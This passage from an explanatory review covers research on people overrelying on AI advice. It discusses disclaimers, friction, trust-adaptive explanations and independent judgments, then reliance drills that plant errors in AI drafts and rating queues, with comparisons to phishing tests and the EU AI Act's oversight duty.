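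*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* tested friction on longer AI output. Its 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some first had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, others had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. People who examined the assumptions revised their opinion of the draft more often than people who got no questions. But overreliance differed significantly only between two of the friction designs, and neither differed significantly from having no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the questions about assumptions worked better.

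### Changing how a language model gives advice

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared three ways of changing a language model's advice. Each of 400 people answered two hard law-school admission questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One group saw the advice unchanged. A second also saw a reminder to verify it, and a third saw highlights on words the model was uncertain about. The fourth group saw an argument or calculation that led towards the answer but didn't state it.

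On the admission questions, half of the advice was wrong. The table covers cases where the person and the model first disagreed.

| Advice | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

All three changes reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but only the disclaimer did so without reducing acceptance of right advice. If the same rates held in 100 disagreements where the model was right in 75, highlighting would gain at most 4.5 correct answers and lose 10.5, and leaving the answer unstated would gain at most 4.75 and lose 6. The gains are upper limits because each question had five options, so many people who rejected wrong advice went back to a wrong answer of their own. Neither drop in acceptance of right advice was statistically significant,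 but both changes would still probably cause a net loss of correct answers.

On the jar task, leaving out the final number reduced the share of people who moved at all towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%, but it also reduced the share who moved towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%. None of the three changes significantly improved the balance between the two on this task. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people decided the missing calculation wasn't worth the effort.

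### Help that adapts to trust

Giving everyone the same remedy will make some people who are already too cautious even more cautious. *Adjust for Trust* therefore adapted the AI's behaviour to each person's latest trust rating, out of 10. When the rating was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. When the rating was above 8, it added reasons why its answer might be wrong.

After several experiments with a simulated assistant, the researchers tried the method with a real language model, Llama 3.1, on science questions, with 30 people in each group. The model answered each question ten times and recommended the most common answer. The researchers used the reasoning from one attempt that gave this answer as the supporting explanation. If any attempt reached the other answer, they used its reasoning as the counter-explanation.

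| | Same help throughout | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final accuracy, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Each of the first two rows covers only one kind of advice. But the paper also adds the share of right advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice they accepted, over all moments of low or high trust. That sum fell from 83.5 to 68.2 points. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice is 100 minus this sum, so it grew from 16.5 to 31.8 points. By this measure, people got better at choosing which advice to follow.

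The timing of a remedy seems to matter. With the simulated assistant, doctors' diagnoses became less accurate when supporting explanations appeared on every case, but more accurate when the explanations appeared only when trust was low. On the science questions, a forced ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced overreliance. The supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait, so some of their benefit may have come from the extra time.

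These comparisons are weaker than ordinary randomised ones. The researchers assigned people at random to adaptive or constant help, but not to low or high trust, and the help itself could change later trust. The two columns may therefore cover somewhat different people and moments. The results may also depend on the feedback participants got after every question.

A real assistant would also have to estimate how much its user trusts it. The researchers tried five ways to infer trust from session records, and the best estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust ratings people gave. Even a reliable method could be dangerous because developers could use it to win over people whose distrust was justified. The paper warns against using such a method to manipulate users.

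### Judging separately

Berger and colleagues propose to stop showing people the AI's advice. A person and the AI each judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, decides.

Suppose each person is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. When the AI is right, the final answer is wrong only if both people are wrong, so accuracy is 1 − 0.3² = 91%. When the AI is wrong, both people must be right to outvote it, so accuracy is 0.7² = 49%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy is 82.6%, better than either one person or the AI alone. If the AI is right only half the time, overall accuracy is 70%, the same as one person alone.

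Berger and colleagues tested the idea by recombining people's answers from the ten datasets described earlier. Overall accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher than when people received AI advice. It was 10.4 points higher when the AI was right but 11.9 points lower when the AI was wrong. In disagreements, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when the AI was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. People who saw the AI's advice sided with it 34% and 20% of the time, respectively.

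The arrangement therefore remedies underreliance more than overreliance. At these rates, it does better than advice when the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements. In the ten datasets, the AI was right in about 62% of them. If human review is meant to catch rare but dangerous AI errors, separate judgments could make things worse.

The comparison also isn't quite fair, since the arrangement needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and a second opinion might improve ordinary AI advice as well. No one in these datasets worked as a tiebreaker, and someone who knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed might judge the case differently.

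Cohen and colleagues tried a version that needs no second person. A program accepted the AI's answer when its probability was much higher than the next option's, and otherwise kept the student's answer. They calculated afterwards, from existing answers, that this would have raised accuracy on the visual puzzles from 60.5% to 69.5%.

### Better judgment or more caution?

Converting the published rates into d′ and the criterion makes the remedies easier to compare. A higher d′ means evaluators are better at telling right advice from wrong, while a higher criterion means only that they are more cautious. The friction figures use the calculated rates for right advice.

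| Remedy | d′ before | d′ after | Criterion before | Criterion after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction, finding the ingredient | 0.22 | 0.49 | −0.47 | −0.19 |
| Friction, complete decision | 0.42 | 0.42 | +0.32 | +0.44 |
| Disclaimer, admission questions | 0.26 | 0.70 | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| Highlighting, admission questions | 0.26 | 0.36 | −0.28 | +0.13 |
| Unstated answer, admission questions | 0.26 | 0.53 | −0.28 | +0.07 |
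| Unstated answer, jars | 0.30 | 0.26 | −1.19 | −0.31 |
| Separate judgments, ten datasets | 0.43 | 0.48 | +0.63 | −0.31 |

Most of these remedies changed how much advice people accepted more reliably than how well they told right advice from wrong. The disclaimer raised d′ the most, by 0.44, but each group had at most about 100 trials with right advice and 100 with wrong advice, so the margin of error is roughly 0.5. The result also comes from just two questions. It would be surprising if a generic sentence, identical on right and wrong advice, were the best way to help people tell them apart.

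The more promising remedies gave people something new to check: the AI's explanations for the admission questions, quotes without a verdict in the fact-checking experiment, and counter-explanations for people with high trust. A warning alone adds no information about the item, so it can improve choices only if people could have checked the advice but didn't, as with the tissue images.

Nearly all this evidence comes from people doing an unfamiliar task in a single session. The warning experiments with recorded lengths took about 14 minutes, the meal experiment 15, and the comparison of language-model advice less than ten. The only professionals were the doctors in *Adjust for Trust*, with 20 in each group, apart from the medical datasets that Berger and colleagues reused.

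Bo and colleagues expect that people who see the same disclaimer every day may learn to ignore it. Friction might stay effective longer because people can't skip it. But a reviewer with 200 items to finish would spend an hour and 40 minutes on 30-second waits, and would have good reason to look for a way around them.

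## Planting errors in real workplaces

An organisation that already uses AI needs to know whether its staff would catch an AI mistake during ordinary work. Hunter and colleagues propose testing this with a reliance drill, in which the organisation secretly worsens the AI's advice and checks whether staff follow it.

The strict definition of overreliance compares how well users do with the AI to how well they would have done alone. In a workplace, that comparison affects the remedy. A doctor who accepts a wrong dose may already have believed it was right, in which case the doctor needs to learn about the drug, and a reminder to check the AI's drafts won't help. A drill only shows whether the user accepts the error, so the organisation has to measure or assume what the user would have done alone.

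### A drill for doctors' emails

In Hunter and colleagues' hypothetical example, doctors use an AI assistant to draft replies to patients and can edit each draft or send it unchanged. The drill has five steps.

1. The investigators choose what kind of mistake to plant. Accuracy matters more than speed here, and doctors are usually reliable on their own, so any mistake that could harm a patient makes the draft worse than the doctor's own reply.
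2. They assess the risk. The email system can block anything a doctor tries to send during the drill. Most messages aren't urgent, and doctors could suspend drills when one is.
3. They run the drill on perhaps one email in a thousand. The language model adds a little false medical information to its draft, and the system flags any doctor who tries to send it.
4. They check for harm, including excessive distrust. In a debriefing, they explain that the AI makes mistakes but can also point out illnesses that a doctor might overlook.
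5. They correct overreliance. Doctors who missed the error find out immediately, and if many did, the organisation could run a training course.

The first step assumes that doctors would have got the answer right without a draft. A hospital could test this by having doctors answer some messages without one and asking colleagues to check the replies for errors.

Hunter and colleagues report no results from an actual drill, and it is unclear whether any organisation has run one since. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests a similar test in its *Human review* guidance. It lists "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information as an option for making sure that people who review AI decisions contribute something meaningful.

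The closest evidence comes from a simulation. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so we can't tell from the simulation how many of these mistakes they would have made without AI.

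### What phishing tests have shown

Hunter and colleagues compare reliance drills to phishing simulations, in which an organisation sends its staff fake scam emails. Anyone who clicks a link in one usually lands on a page of advice about spotting scams.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing tests on more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. Some emails fooled 1–2% of recipients, while others fooled 30%. An organisation could therefore seem to improve just by sending easier-to-spot emails, and the same applies to planted AI errors. Ho and colleagues conclude that any assessment of training needs a control group that gets the same tests but no training.

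The control group saw an ordinary error page after clicking. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later test, but they may already have been more conscientious.

*Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes an experiment in which training may have done harm. Half of the participants saw a training page after falling for a test. That half clicked on 3,593 fake emails in total, while the half without training clicked on 3,087. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) attributes the benefit of such training to the periodic reminder of the threat, because employees rarely read the material.

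One possible reason for the harm is that clicking on a test has no bad consequences. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 rounds of tests at a university. People who clicked on one test clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. The researchers attribute much of the gap to lasting differences between people, but estimate that the click and the training page together raised the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that appealed to emotion or explained how to report a suspicious email largely removed this effect. The study wasn't randomised, so these estimates depend on its statistical adjustments.

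This suggests that the fifth step of a reliance drill is the weakest. A drill may measure overreliance well but do little to reduce it.

The comparison with phishing drills has limits. Employees lose little by ignoring a suspicious email, but a doctor who rejects every AI draft loses all the help the AI could give. A drill with AI advice therefore also has to record how people treat correct advice. Scam emails also often contain warning signs, such as an odd sender's address, while a false claim in a fluent medical email may have none. Still, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* describes phishing as a problem of attention more than knowledge. A doctor who knows the right dose but only skims the draft would probably miss an error for the same reason.

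### False threats in airport baggage

Airport security has a precedent that is closer in some ways. Threat image projection software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Once the screener responds or fails to respond, the software immediately reveals that the threat was fictional. The test is part of the real work, as a planted error in an AI draft would be.

But screeners who miss a fictional gun aren't deferring to wrong advice, because nobody told them the bag was safe. To test deference, the software would also have to label some of these bags "clear" so that researchers could compare how many threats screeners miss with and without the label.

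### Why one missed error says little about one person

Suppose that 80 of 100 employees are careful and miss 20% of planted errors, while the other 20 are careless and miss 60%. The table shows how many of them a manager would flag under two rules.

| Rule | Careful employees flagged | Careless employees flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the only planted error | 16 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Misses at least five of ten planted errors | About 3 of 80 | About 17 of 20 |

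If each employee gets only one planted error, most of the people the manager flags for missing it are careful. Phishing tests show a similar pattern. Ho and colleagues found that a typical test email fooled about 10% of employees, but more than 56% clicked a link in at least one during the study.

In the email example, a doctor who handles 20 drafts a day would meet a planted error about once every 50 working days. At that frequency, collecting ten errors per doctor would take around two years, too long to assess doctors individually. But a hospital with 100 such doctors would collect about 100 in ten weeks, enough to estimate its overall miss rate to within roughly 10 percentage points.

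### Planted checks in a team that rates AI outputs

A rating team is a safer place to plant errors because the manager can hold back the grades. Experts first agree on the correct grades for a set of outputs. The manager then adds these outputs to the normal queue with a true critique, a false critique or no critique. Different raters should see different versions of the same output. Some outputs should be sound and others flawed.

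In a hypothetical example, ten raters each grade 200 items a week, including four planted items of each kind. After ten weeks, the manager has 400 grades for each kind.

| Critique | Correct grades |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| True | 90% |
| False | 68% |

When raters see false critiques, their unaided accuracy, here 80%, is a fairer pass mark than 100%, because they make some mistakes even without critiques. This team falls 12 points short of that mark. The margin of error is about 6 points if the grades are independent, and somewhat wider in practice.

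The AI critic may still be worth using after a failed test. If 5% of its real critiques are false, it raises accuracy by 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 12 = 8.9 points. The manager might still want to act if the faults that raters miss are dangerous.

The planted grades must not end up in training data. Each planted item needs an identifier on a list that raters can't see, and the export program should remove everything on that list. In this example it should remove exactly 1,200 grades, which is easy to check. If developers also train the critic on past critiques, they have to remove the false critiques from that data too.

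A false critique can also affect grades on real items. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people kept making a simulated AI's mistake after they stopped using it. If a critique convinces a rater that a real drug doesn't exist, the rater may mark down the next few answers that mention it. Correcting the rater right after the planted item prevents this but puts them on guard for the rest of the day. The alternative is to correct the rater at the end of the day and hold back that day's grades until someone has checked the related items.

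### Objections to drills

The most serious objection is the risk to people who never agreed to take part. A hospital that plants false medical information creates a new danger, and even if the email containing it is blocked, the patient waits longer for an answer. Hunter and colleagues reply that investigators should use real work only if they are confident they can stop a drill before it does serious harm. They would confine military drills to a training environment, and consider nuclear command too dangerous for any drill in real operations. These limits are sensible, but they exclude many of the settings where overreliance would do the most damage. Organisations in those settings would have to use simulations, where people may be more alert than usual.

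Employees may also resent the tests. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that people could become anxious if they might be tricked at any time, and recommend monitoring morale. Ho and colleagues cite studies of phishing tests in which employees who volunteered for interviews welcomed the tests as practice, but also others that found stress and fatigue from too many warnings. Employees can't withdraw as easily as research participants can, so the organisation owes them some openness. It could announce that tests will happen without saying when, and report results for teams instead of individuals. Punishing someone for a single miss would be unpopular, and also unfair because one miss is such weak evidence about a person.

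Drills could also make people distrust good advice, or turn to unmonitored AI tools to avoid being tested. Hunter and colleagues suggest a randomised trial with about 150 medical students answering 50 to 100 questions. One group would work without AI and a second with it. A third would use AI but get wrong advice on one or two unscored questions, followed by feedback. If the third group then did worse than the second on the rest of the test, the drill might have made students too suspicious. An optional fourth group would get the same wrong advice without feedback, to test whether the feedback matters.

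People may learn to recognise the tests. If every planted error is a wrong dose, doctors can pass by checking only doses. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) tried to keep its phishing tests unpredictable by splitting employees into 30 random groups, varying the timing and never sending anyone the same email twice. The random groups also made it harder for colleagues to warn each other. Organisations running reliance drills could do the same, and could audit a sample of ordinary work for natural errors. If staff catch more planted errors over time but no more natural ones, they have probably learned to spot the drills.

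### What the EU AI Act requires

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the European Union's AI Act as the first EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly. Under *Article 14* (European Commission), providers of high-risk AI systems must, "as appropriate and proportionate", enable the people who oversee them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, and to disregard or override that output.

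Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure overreliance or run a drill. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that it makes the provider responsible for awareness of overreliance, although overreliance happens in the organisation using the system and partly depends on conditions there. That organisation has a separate duty to choose competent overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness duty to be hard to enforce, because it is often impossible to say what an unbiased decision would have been. Planting errors would help with this, at least for the test items, because their correct answers are known.

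The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias, which could give providers a reason to test for overreliance. Article 14 probably would not cover a team that rates ordinary chatbot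 answers, because its AI critic is unlikely to count as a high-risk system.
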